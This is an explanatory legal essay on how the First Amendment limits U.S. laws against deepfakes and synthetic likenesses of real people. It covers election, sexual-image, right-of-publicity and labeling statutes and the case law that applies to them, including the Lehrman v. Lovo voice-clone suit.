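# Free Speech Limits on Laws Against Deepfakes of Real People

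## What kinds of law restrict synthetic depictions of real people, and how do courts test them?

A deepfake is a realistic computer-made image, video or recording of something that a real person did not do or say. "Synthetic depiction" is a broader term for any computer-generated or computer-altered image, video or recording that shows a real person. Since 2019 most American states have passed laws against some of these depictions, and in 2025 Congress added a federal one. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which binds the states as well as Congress, forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts test these laws as restrictions on speech because a video communicates ideas whatever software produced it.

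How the law treats a deepfake depends largely on its use. During the 2026 campaign season, deepfakes showed Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, in an invented "throuple" with the Democratic representatives Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026). As a campaign message, such a video is political speech, which has the strongest free speech protection, though a state election law may still require a label. If a car dealer used the same face and voice to sell trucks, Massie could probably sue for unauthorized commercial use of his identity, and the dealer would have a weak free speech defense. A suit over likeness would be much harder to win against a director who put a synthetic Massie into a drama about Congress, because the drama would be an expressive work (a film,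 book, game, song, news report, parody or the like). If the video were so absurd that no sensible viewer believed it, a defamation suit would probably fail too, because viewers would not take it as a statement of fact about him. A sexually explicit version could lead to criminal charges.

### Four kinds of statute

Likeness and replica laws protect a person's control over their own identity. The oldest is the right of publicity, which exists mostly under state law and lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. Newer statutes use the term "digital replica" for a highly realistic computer-generated version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Tennessee's law allows triple damages for knowing violations, according to *Deepfake laws around the world*, a guide from Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. Congress has considered a national replica law, the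 NO FAKES Act.

Election deepfake laws target the deception of voters, and they have spread quickly. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present* counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in political communications on January 9, 2026. Maryland became the thirtieth, according to *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* from the advocacy group Public Citizen, and *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* from the legislation-tracking firm MultiState counted 31 by July. The laws differ on whether a disclaimer makes a video lawful, how long before a vote they apply, and who is liable. One statute in the law firm Orrick's *US AI Law Tracker* (2026) covers the 90 days before an election and exempts any message with a clear and conspicuous notice that it includes AI-generated content. Its remedies are court orders and, in certain circumstances,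 damages. Courts have blocked several election laws, including California's in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

Laws against sexual deepfakes are the most common kind. Ballotpedia found them in 46 states in January 2026. Some states extended existing laws on intimate images or child sexual abuse material to cover AI output, while Louisiana wrote separate ones, according to WashU Law's table of these statutes, *Explicit Images*. Michigan's law has typical elements. The deepfake must show the person in a sexual act, a reasonable viewer must be able to identify the person, and the offender must have known, or reasonably should have known, that it would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. The penalty is up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $3,000, the technology news site 404 Media reported. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, adds criminal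 penalties for publishing such images without consent. It also sets up notice and takedown, a system in which platforms must remove material within 48 hours of a valid notice, before any court has ruled. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*.

Labeling laws allow synthetic depictions but require a disclosure that they are synthetic. The European Union's AI Act includes such a requirement. In the United States, MultiState (2025) expected state bills requiring watermarks, digital signatures or cryptographic provenance tags (data attached to a file that records where it came from). It also expected legislators to shift their focus from the people who post deepfakes to the companies whose tools and servers they use. Labeling laws overlap with election laws, since a statute that forbids unlabeled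 campaign deepfakes in practice requires anyone who posts one to label it.

### The constitutional test

The Supreme Court recently stated the test in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. A court looks at the burden the law imposes and the kind of speech it burdens.

A court begins by asking whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A noise ordinance is content-neutral, since an officer can enforce it without listening to the words. An officer enforcing a deepfake statute has to watch the video and decide whether it shows a candidate, a nude body, or a real person at all. Most of these statutes are therefore content-based on their face. A law can also be content-based if the state's reason for having it is dislike of what the speech conveys.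 Courts presume that content-based laws are unconstitutional. Laws that favor one opinion over another are even harder to defend, and the Supreme Court restated in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that such viewpoint discrimination is an "egregious form" of content regulation. A statute that banned deepfakes damaging to a candidate but allowed flattering ones would be open to challenge as viewpoint discrimination.

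The presumption gives way if the speech belongs to one of a few historic categories that the First Amendment does not protect, or protects much less. Four matter here:

- Defamation is a false statement of fact that injures someone's reputation.
- Fraud is a material falsehood on which a victim relies, and which causes the victim actual injury.
- Obscenity is sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, depicts sex in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Most nudity and much pornography falls outside this definition.
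- A true threat is a serious expression of an intent to commit violence against someone.

Incitement, child pornography and speech integral to a crime are also on the list. A law that punishes only speech within these categories need only pass rational-basis review, which any reasonably conceivable justification satisfies. Deepfakes are not a category on the list, and a legislature cannot add them by finding that they do more harm than good. To add a category, the government must produce evidence of a long tradition of prohibiting that kind of speech. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court refused to let Colorado combine several separate traditions of regulation into one broader category. A state that argued for an exception for "deceptive synthetic media" by combining defamation, fraud and invasion of privacy would fail for the same reason. It could still punish a particular deepfake that was defamatory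 or fraudulent.

Strict scrutiny applies to content-based laws that restrict protected speech. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Few laws pass. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court could name only one speech case in which it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it, a 2010 decision on material support for foreign terrorist organizations. It described the test as fatal in practice except in truly extraordinary circumstances. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws and to laws that burden protected speech only incidentally. The state must show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but the law need not be the least restrictive means. Advertising has its own intermediate test.

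The level of scrutiny a court chooses often decides the case, but drafting can still make a difference at the last step, fit. There, the court compares the law with narrower ones the legislature could have written, such as a law limited to people who know the video is fake, to videos a reasonable viewer would believe, or to cases with proof of injury. Exemptions for uses such as news or satire do part of this narrowing.

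It also matters who must prove whether an exemption applies, as a passage in *Paxton* on older internet laws shows. Congress had once made it a crime to post certain sexual material online and had allowed age checks only as an affirmative defense, which the accused must raise after being charged. The Supreme Court treated that law as a ban because prosecutors could charge even a publisher who had checked ages properly. It did not treat the Texas statute as a ban, partly because the state had to plead and prove that the age check was missing. By the same reasoning, a satire exemption protects satirists better if the state must prove that a video was not satire than if the satirist must prove that it was.

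### Why a falsehood can be protected speech

Under *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a deepfake does not lose First Amendment protection simply because it is false. Xavier Alvarez, at his first meeting as a member of a California water board, falsely said that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made that lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike down the Act, in two opinions with different reasoning.

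Justice Kennedy wrote for four justices. The government had quoted earlier decisions that called false statements valueless, but Kennedy answered that those cases all involved some further harm, such as a ruined reputation, a swindle or an invasion of privacy. The Stolen Valor Act targeted "falsity and nothing more". It covered a lie told to anyone, anywhere, for any reason, and Kennedy reasoned that if Congress could punish that lie, it could draw up a list of other subjects on which lying was a crime. Applying the strictest test, he found that the government had not shown that lies like Alvarez's actually weakened the honors system, or why true speech would fail to correct them. People had seen through Alvarez before the FBI began to investigate, and critics ridiculed his claim online.

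Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, reached the same result by applying intermediate scrutiny. He accepted that false statements about easily checked facts usually contribute less to debate than true ones, and that governments often have good reason to forbid them. But existing laws against false statements contain limits. Fraud requires a material misrepresentation, reliance and injury. Defamation concerns statements that harm someone's reputation. Laws against impersonating an official tend to cover acts of impersonation and may require that someone was deceived into doing something. Trademark law typically requires likely confusion among customers. The Stolen Valor Act had no such limit, and Breyer suggested that Congress try a narrower law. He warned that politics is the hardest setting, because a lie there is more likely to change what people do and a prosecution is more likely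 to serve as censorship.

Because neither opinion had five votes, lower courts have disagreed over which one binds them, and the choice matters considerably for deepfake laws. Under Breyer's approach, a statute has a fair chance of surviving if it covers only knowing fakes that viewers take as real and that injure an identifiable person, since whether somebody spoke certain words on a certain day is the kind of checkable fact Breyer had in mind. Under Kennedy's approach, the state must prove that correction does not work. There is a serious argument that correction works less well against a convincing video than against a boast at a water board meeting, particularly if the video appears the night before a vote. But the state must support that argument with evidence, because Kennedy's plurality refused to assume that correction would fail.

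Both opinions draw on a rule from defamation law. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court held that a public official can recover damages for a defamatory falsehood only if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later decisions extended the rule to public figures. Lawyers call this state of mind "actual malice", though it does not require spite. The rule protects honest error because people who fear punishment for every mistake will also hold back true statements. Private individuals who sue usually have to prove only carelessness.

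Actual malice is easier to prove against the maker of a deepfake than against someone who shares it. The maker knows the event never happened, so a politician who sues the maker is already partway to proving it, provided that viewers would take the video as a real recording. Someone who shared the video may have believed it, so the state of mind a statute requires for liability (scienter) matters a great deal for sharers and platforms. Michigan's "reasonably should have known" standard, which concerns the harm, is much easier to meet than actual malice.

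### Labels and compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so it also applies to laws that require labels on deepfakes instead of banning them. The Supreme Court discussed the leading examples of compelled speech in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, a 2024 decision on two state laws about content moderation by social media companies. Florida once required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized, and Massachusetts tried to make parade organizers admit a group whose message they did not want to include. The Court struck down the first requirement and barred the second because each changed what the speaker was communicating. A mandatory label also changes the speaker's message, even if only slightly.

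Under an exception for commercial speech, including advertising, the government may require businesses to disclose factual, noncontroversial information if the requirement does not unduly burden expression. A notice that a congressman in a truck commercial is computer-generated would easily qualify. The same notice on a satirical campaign video would not, because the video is not commercial and the notice may spoil the joke, so the state would probably have to defend it under a stricter test. Whether a disclosure is factual can also be disputed. The federal appeals court that reviewed Texas's age-verification law upheld the age checks but rejected the state's required health warnings on pornographic sites as compelled speech, Tech Policy Press reported.

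### Challenging a whole statute

A speaker can challenge a deepfake law as applied, arguing that it is invalid for the speaker's own conduct, or on its face, arguing that it is invalid in general. Outside free speech cases, a facial challenge succeeds only if the law has no valid applications, or at least no plainly legitimate sweep. The First Amendment's overbreadth rule is easier to meet. It lets a court strike down the whole law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. Courts allow this because an overbroad law silences people who will never go to court.

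*Moody* made it harder to challenge a law on its face, which means asking a court to strike it down entirely. NetChoice, a trade association, had brought such challenges against Florida and Texas laws restricting how platforms moderate posts. The arguments focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back because no lower court had considered what else the laws covered, such as direct messages, Gmail's filters, Etsy reviews or Venmo payments. A court must first work out everything the law regulates, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the constitutional ones. A year later, in *Paxton*, the challengers argued that Texas's age-verification law might make a site check ages even for pages suitable for minors. The Court said this would not be enough to strike down the law on its face, because they had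 not tried to show how many sites it would affect.

Anyone who wants a deepfake statute struck down in full must now account for both the fake endorsements and investment scams it validly forbids and the parodies it should leave alone. Building that record takes time. Florida's social media law, which a federal judge first blocked in 2021, was still in court in June 2026, when the same judge denied both sides a ruling without trial, Masnick and Gellis reported on the technology policy site Techdirt. A narrower suit can be quicker. Kaley Chiles, the therapist in *Chiles*, challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors only as it applied to her own talk with clients, and won without having to show that the law was invalid for anyone else.

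### Whether the 2025 and 2026 decisions changed the test

The Court changed its approach in *Paxton*, though how much is open to argument. In 2004 it had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law meant to keep minors from online pornography. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) describes the test in *Paxton* as less stringent. The majority reasoned that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, which makes the burden on adults incidental. Howe (2025), in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, recounts that Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought the law plainly required strict scrutiny because it was a content-based burden on speech that is protected for adults. FIRE, a free speech group, complained in *Supreme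 Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the Court had in effect created a class of "partially protected speech".

Later events give that worry some support. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media, and Masnick and Gellis regard the ruling as extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that NetChoice was preparing in October to take the case to the Supreme Court.

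In *Chiles*, by contrast, eight justices agreed in March 2026 that content-based laws trigger strict scrutiny and that licensed professionals get no lesser protection. Justice Kagan's concurrence, joined only by Justice Sotomayor, may qualify this. According to a commentary in the Daily Journal (2026), a legal newspaper, the concurrence reserves strict scrutiny for laws that discriminate by viewpoint, which would make laws that single out a subject easier to defend. In June 2026 the Court also held that limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates violate the First Amendment, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court issues opinion in National Republican Senatorial Committee* (2026), so there is little sign that the Court is generally relaxing First Amendment limits on election laws.

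The general test still applies to deepfake laws after *Paxton*. The decision helps election laws least, because campaign videos are not obscene, even for minors. It helps sexual image laws somewhat, because part of what they cover is already unprotected, but the Texas law let adults see the material once they had proved their age, while most sexual deepfake laws are outright bans. The most useful passage for a state may be the Court's reasoning that strict scrutiny cannot be the right test for laws that are traditional, widespread and not thought to raise a serious First Amendment problem. A new statute on political deepfakes does not fit that description, but the right of publicity comes much closer, at least when an advertiser uses someone's face to sell a product.

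## When can the law forbid a synthetic likeness in advertising and trade?

A state can forbid advertisers to use a real person's face or voice without permission. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on some 25,000 posters without asking her. The legislature responded the next year by banning the use of a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. That rule is still in sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. It now covers voices too, and actors have used it against AI voice clones.

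The rule also places little burden on speakers. A car dealer who may not use Thomas Massie's face can still say anything it likes about its trucks and can hire someone who agrees to appear. A satirist who wants to mock Massie cannot substitute someone else.

### What a person must prove

Where judges developed the right of publicity, as in California, a plaintiff typically has to show that the defendant used their identity without consent, gained an advantage from it, and caused an injury. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), federal judge J. Paul Oetken listed the elements of New York's slightly different statutory claim as use of a person's name, portrait, picture or voice, within New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent. New York courts give "advertising" and "trade" their ordinary meanings. Advertising is use in an advertisement or solicitation for a product or service,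 and trade is use that would draw business to the firm.

Neither version requires proof that the defendant deceived anyone. A truck commercial with a synthetic likeness of Massie would therefore infringe his rights even if a caption disclosed that the likeness was computer-generated and that Massie had no connection to the dealer.

### Why advertising has less protection

The Supreme Court set the test for advertising in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), which struck down a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. It applies to commercial speech, which at its core is speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. A court asks four questions in order:

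1. Does the advertisement concern lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content?
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than the interest requires?

The First Amendment does not protect an advertisement that is misleading or promotes something illegal, so the state can ban it without meeting the rest of the test. New York's ban served a substantial interest in saving energy, but it was broader than necessary because it also barred advertisements for efficient devices. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the Court relaxed the limit on breadth to require only a reasonable fit, so the state need not choose the least restrictive means.

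The Court had explained the lower protection in a 1976 case on drug prices. Advertisers can check claims about their own products more easily than reporters can check the news, and the profit motive makes them less likely to stay silent for fear of the law. Both reasons apply well to synthetic endorsements, and the dealer knows whether Massie agreed to appear.

Under this test, a state can ban outright a realistic fake endorsement with no disclosure because it is misleading, just as it can ban a fake celebrity's pitch for an investment scam. The truck commercial with an honest caption is a harder case, because the Court has held that a state may not ban advertising that is only potentially misleading if the advertiser can present it without deception. If the caption prevents deception, the state needs a different interest, such as a person's control over the commercial use of their identity.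 A consent requirement directly advances that interest and doesn't restrict the advertiser's other speech, so it would probably survive.

A later decision, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), makes this less certain. The Court applied "heightened" scrutiny to a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of pharmacy records in marketing, because the law singled out particular speakers and content. Publicity laws also single out advertising. But Vermont was trying to weaken a message it disliked, whereas a rule requiring a person's consent applies whatever the advertiser is selling.

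### Imitated voices before AI

Courts had to deal with convincing imitations long before voice cloning. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a commercial, and her agent refused. The agency, which had a license for the song, then hired one of her former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The commercial did not use Midler's name or picture, but people who knew her told her it sounded exactly like her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) a federal appeals court held that an advertiser commits a wrong under California law when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The court relied on judge-made law because California's likeness statute covered only a person's actual voice. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

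*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) applied the same rule to Tom Waits, a singer with a gravelly voice who refused on principle to make commercials. Frito-Lay's agency hired an imitator for a Doritos advertisement modeled on a Waits song that mocked advertising. The appeals court upheld the jury's award of $375,000 in compensation, more than half of it for injury to Waits's feelings, and $2 million in punitive damages. Frito-Lay argued that Waits was claiming ownership of a singing style. But the trial judge had told the jury that anyone was free to use a style, and that the defendants could be liable only if the imitation was close enough to make listeners think they were hearing Waits.

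The rule from these cases applies to a voice clone that a company deliberately makes from a star's recordings. It applies less clearly when a model produces a voice that happens to resemble someone, because *Midler* required deliberate imitation. It also does not protect people whose voices few listeners know.

The Supreme Court has decided only one right of publicity case, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), and it involved a news broadcast rather than an advertisement. A television reporter filmed Hugo Zacchini's human cannonball act at an Ohio fair after Zacchini had asked him not to, and the station showed the whole act, about 15 seconds long, on the evening news. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not prevent Ohio from making the station pay. The majority compared the right of publicity to copyright and reasoned that payment gives performers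 a reason to create acts worth watching.

Defenders of likeness laws can cite *Zacchini* as a narrow precedent for protecting a performer's livelihood, even against a news broadcaster. The station had shown Zacchini's entire act, he sought payment, not a court order stopping the broadcast, and the majority said that a mere report of his performance would be a very different case. A synthetic video of a singer performing a song she never sang uses her identity without taking an act she performed.

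### Cloned voices in *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Lovo sold subscriptions to a text-to-speech service. According to the complaint, which a judge must accept as true at this stage, a Lovo employee hired the voice actor Paul Lehrman for $1,200 in 2020 through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers. The employee promised that the recordings would be used only for research. A Lovo co-founder had paid another actor, Linnea Sage, $400 to record what he called test scripts for radio advertisements. In 2023 Lehrman and Sage heard a podcast in which part of the narration sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice under the name "Kyle Snow" and a clone of hers as "Sally Coleman".

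Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in July 2025.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A digital clone counts as a person's "voice" |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights that it did not have |
| Breach of contract | Survived | Lovo's messages to the actors limited what it could do with the recordings |
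| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo played part of the real recording in promotional material |
| Copyright, for AI training | Failed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain how training worked |
| Copyright, for the clones' output | Failed | Copyright in a recording does not cover a new recording that imitates it |
| Federal false endorsement | Failed | The voices were the actors' product, and did not work as a brand |
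| Federal false advertising | Failed | Lovo openly marketed the voices as clones |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Failed | They repeated the contract claim, or state law displaced them |

Lovo's main defense to the Civil Rights Law claim was that the New York legislature, by adding a section on digital replicas of dead performers in 2021, had left out replicas of living people. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in a suit by the actress Lindsay Lohan against a video game company, that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention the living. Oetken also held that Lovo could not avoid liability by giving the clones invented names.

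Under the ruling, each new clip the software produced might count as a fresh publication and restart New York's one-year limit on suing. Lovo's customers could also be liable under the same statute if they used the clones commercially.

The ruling is weaker evidence on free speech because Lovo raised no First Amendment defense, so Oetken did not have to decide how far the Constitution limits the claim. Lovo used the clones in its own promotional videos, which is ordinary advertising. The First Amendment question would be much harder if a customer used "Kyle Snow" to narrate a documentary.

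No trial will settle the matter soon, because the case is paused. The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo moved to dismiss its training claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which liquidates a company, and Oetken paused the case on May 28, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company listed assets of only $245,224.

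Courts may answer this question in other suits. In October 2026 a California judge refused to dismiss claims against Google by David Greene, a former NPR host, over an AI voice in its NotebookLM product (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have filed a proposed class action accusing the music generator Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*).

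### False endorsement

The false endorsement claim that failed against Lovo would be stronger against the car dealer. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets a person sue over a use of their identity that is likely to confuse consumers about whether that person sponsors or approves a product. Woody Allen used it in 1985 against a video rental chain that had put a lookalike in its advertisements. The plaintiff need not be a celebrity, but consumers must recognize the person well enough to infer an endorsement.

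Lehrman and Sage, by contrast, sold their voices as a service, and in Oetken's view trademark law protects a voice only when it mainly identifies where a product comes from. He relied on a case about a baseball calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth was recognizable, but the photographs showed what was in the calendar and did not suggest that he or his family had sponsored it. Oetken also worried that if the Lanham Act protected Lehrman's voice, Lehrman could sue a newcomer whose natural voice happened to resemble his, because the Act does not require intent.

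Because the claim depends on confusion, it covers little beyond the misleading advertising that *Central Hudson* leaves unprotected. It is therefore less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the right of publicity, but defendants can avoid liability more easily because a prominent caption may remove the confusion.

### New York's label for people who do not exist

New York also regulates advertisements with invented people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in December 2025 that requires advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" a synthetic performer, and it took effect on June 9, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State of Mind* (2026) describes a synthetic performer as an AI-generated figure that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognizable as any identifiable person. The law therefore does not require a label for replicas of real people, though an advertiser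 who clones a film star needs the star's written consent.

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law does not expressly let private individuals sue, so the state attorney general would probably enforce it, according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff said New York was the only state with such a rule and that a similar bill was pending in California.

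New York's disclosure duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone (Croke Fairchild, *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026). That could matter in court because the exception for factual disclosures in advertising began as a way to prevent deception, and the federal appeals court that covers New York has been inconsistent about extending it beyond that purpose. In 1996 the court blocked a Vermont rule that required labels on milk from hormone-treated cows, because consumers' curiosity alone did not justify compelling speech. In 2009 it upheld a New York City public health rule that required chain restaurants to post calorie counts. New York would do better to argue that viewers mistake synthetic performers for real customers or models than to argue that viewers would simply like to know.

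### Where commercial speech ends

All of this depends on a court finding that the speech is commercial, and speech is not commercial just because it earns money. Newspapers, publishers and film studios all sell speech for profit. The advertisement in *New York Times v. Sullivan* was a paid appeal for support of the civil rights movement, and the Supreme Court gave it full protection. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), which concerned a condom maker's pamphlets on sexual health, the Court considered whether the pamphlets were advertisements, whether they referred to a specific product, and whether the company had an economic motive. No single factor was enough, but together they made the pamphlets commercial speech.

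**An advertisement for an expressive work.** Suppose a studio lawfully makes a drama with a synthetic Massie and puts ten seconds of him in the trailer. The trailer is an advertisement, but courts generally let the maker of a protected work use a person's likeness to show what the work contains. Otherwise the studio could show his likeness in the drama but not in advertisements for it. New York's disclosure law likewise exempts advertisements for films, television programs, games and similar works if the synthetic performer appears in the advertisement consistently with its use in the work, according to Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated "Synthetic Performers"*. The NO FAKES Act also has an advertising clause.

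The protection ends when the advertisement claims more than the work contains. In *Cher v. Forum International* (1982), a magazine had lawfully bought an interview with the singer, but an appeals court held it liable because its advertisements suggested that she endorsed the magazine. A trailer in which the synthetic Massie urges people to buy tickets would have the same problem.

A program can also be an advertisement. In *Facenda v. NFL Films* (2008), the company used old recordings of a dead sportscaster's voice in a 22-minute program about the making of a football video game. The appeals court treated the program, which aired eight times in the three days before the game went on sale, as commercial speech, much like an infomercial.

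**A brand's joke about a celebrity.** Suppose a fast-food chain posts an obviously fake clip of a pop star weeping over the end of a sandwich. A false endorsement claim would be weak because nobody believes the clip, but a publicity claim would still be strong. When Michael Jordan entered the basketball Hall of Fame, a supermarket chain received a free page in a commemorative magazine, where it congratulated him beside its own logo and slogan. The page offered nothing for sale, but in *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014) an appeals court held that it was commercial speech because it promoted the company's brand.

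Humor has not helped advertisers much either. In the late 1980s, Samsung ran an advertisement for video recorders that showed a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game-show board, an obvious reference to Vanna White of *Wheel of Fortune*. The appeals court let her publicity claim go to trial and rejected Samsung's parody defense because the joke was meant to sell video recorders. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the ruling let celebrities control anything that reminded the public of them. His objection is strongest when a brand's post comments on something the celebrity did. Courts have not clearly distinguished that kind of comment from a joke used only to sell a product.

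A comedian posts a synthetic interview with an actor and receives a share of the revenue from advertisements that the platform runs beside it. The video does not propose a transaction, so it has the same protection as a magazine article with advertisements on the facing page. The closest precedent is *Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC* (2001). *Los Angeles Magazine* had altered a film still by computer so that Dustin Hoffman, in his role from *Tootsie*, appeared to wear a designer's new gown. A trial judge awarded him $3 million. The appeals court reversed because the image was part of an article that mixed fashion, humor and comment on films, and the designers had not paid to appear in it. To win, Hoffman would have had to prove that the editors meant readers to think he had really posed in the gown, but the magazine had told readers that it altered the pictures.

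The answer changes if the synthetic actor recommends a sponsor's mattress halfway through the interview. In *Fox*, sellers of housewares at college dormitory parties argued that the parties also taught home economics. The Court still treated the parties as commercial speech, because the sellers could have sold housewares without teaching or taught without selling. The comedian could likewise make the interview without the mattress recommendation.

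State likeness law may cover more than the constitutional category of commercial speech, since a popular video "draws trade" to its maker in the ordinary sense of New York's phrase. New York courts avoid a conflict with the First Amendment by reading the statute to exclude newsworthy uses and matters of public interest, though not an advertisement disguised as an article. That exclusion would cover a synthetic interview about the actor's politics. It might not cover a video that puts the actor's face into an invented story with no news in it, and the maker would then have to rely on the First Amendment's protection for fiction.

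## How far may films, games and biographies recreate a real person?

A filmmaker may tell a story about a real person without permission and may invent scenes and dialogue. Courts have protected novels, films and television dramas of this kind for decades. They have given less protection to video games that reproduce athletes and musicians as digital characters. A film with a synthetic actor has something in common with both kinds of work.

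Suppose a studio makes a thriller starring a digital replica of an actor who died in 2022, without his estate's consent. The replica plays a detective, a role the actor never took in life. Because the film is not an advertisement, the estate cannot rely on the lower protection for commercial speech. The outcome depends on how a court weighs the film's free speech protection as an expressive work against the right of publicity. *Zacchini*, the human cannonball case, gives little guidance on that, so lower courts have devised their own tests.

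### The transformative use test

The most influential test comes from the California Supreme Court's decision in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). Saderup drew the Three Stooges in charcoal and sold the drawing on shirts and lithographs. The company that owned the comedians' rights sued, and the trial court awarded it his $75,000 profit plus $150,000 in legal fees. The Supreme Court upheld the award but rejected the lower courts' view that mass-produced copies of a drawing were not protected speech. Because the copies were protected, it held, judges had to weigh Saderup's expression against the heirs' interest in the value of the Stooges' fame.

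In Comedy III v. Saderup, a case about drawings of the Three Stooges, the California Supreme Court weighed free speech against the right of publicity using an idea from copyright law. It asked whether the work was "transformative", meaning that it added new expression, meaning or message to what it took. Under this test, a court decides whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. The First Amendment does not protect a literal depiction sold for gain with nothing significant added. This is partly for economic reasons, since a fan who wants a picture of the Stooges will not usually accept a parody instead, so the parody takes no business from the heirs, while a skilled conventional portrait does. In close cases, a court can also consider whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it does not,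 the work is generally protected.

The court said that judges applying its test may not grade artistic quality, and that the right of publicity is an economic right that does not let anyone suppress unflattering portrayals. Factual reporting and fictional portrayal can both count as transformative. The court thought Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe might too, because they turned her image into a comment on celebrity. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the same court protected a comic book whose villains, the half-human, half-worm brothers Johnny and Edgar Autumn, lampooned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter.

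In the thriller case, the studio would point to its script, direction, other actors and plot. The estate would answer that the studio spent its money making a replica indistinguishable from the actor's real face and voice, and chose him because audiences would pay to see him. Both descriptions are accurate, so much depends on whether the court examines the replica or the whole film.

### Athletes and musicians in video games

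Samuel Keller was Arizona State's starting quarterback in 2005. That year's edition of *NCAA Football*, a game by Electronic Arts (EA), had an Arizona State quarterback with Keller's jersey number, height, weight, skin tone, hair, throwing hand, facial features and visor preference. EA left out the players' names, though users could upload them. It sent detailed questionnaires to team equipment managers so that it could match the players' habits.

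The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, applied the California test in *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013), usually called *Keller*. The court accepted that video games have full First Amendment protection but ruled against EA by two votes to one, because the game "literally recreates Keller in the very setting" where he had become known. EA had added virtual stadiums, crowds and cheerleaders and let users run a college program for up to thirty seasons, but none of that changed what the virtual Keller was or did. Judge Sidney Thomas, dissenting, compared the athletes' likenesses with the rest of the games and concluded that the creative elements predominated.

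Ten weeks earlier, the Third Circuit had reached the same conclusion under New Jersey law in *Hart v. EA* (2013). Ryan Hart had played quarterback for Rutgers. Justia's *Hart v. Electronic Arts, Inc* (2013) describes his avatar in the 2006 edition, which wore number 13, was six feet two, weighed 197 pounds and had Hart's home town and class year. According to *It's in the Game* (2013), a Temple Law Review note, the judges agreed on the transformative test but disagreed about its result.

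Both courts relied on a 2011 California decision about the rock band No Doubt. The band had licensed its likeness for the game *Band Hero* and spent a day in a motion capture studio to make its avatars accurate. It sued when it learned that players could make the avatars sing other artists' songs. The game could place the avatars in outer space, but the court held that they were still exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. An earlier California court had protected a game about a dancing reporter in the 25th century who shared some catchphrases and clothes with the singer Kierin Kirby, because the character was not a copy of Kirby.

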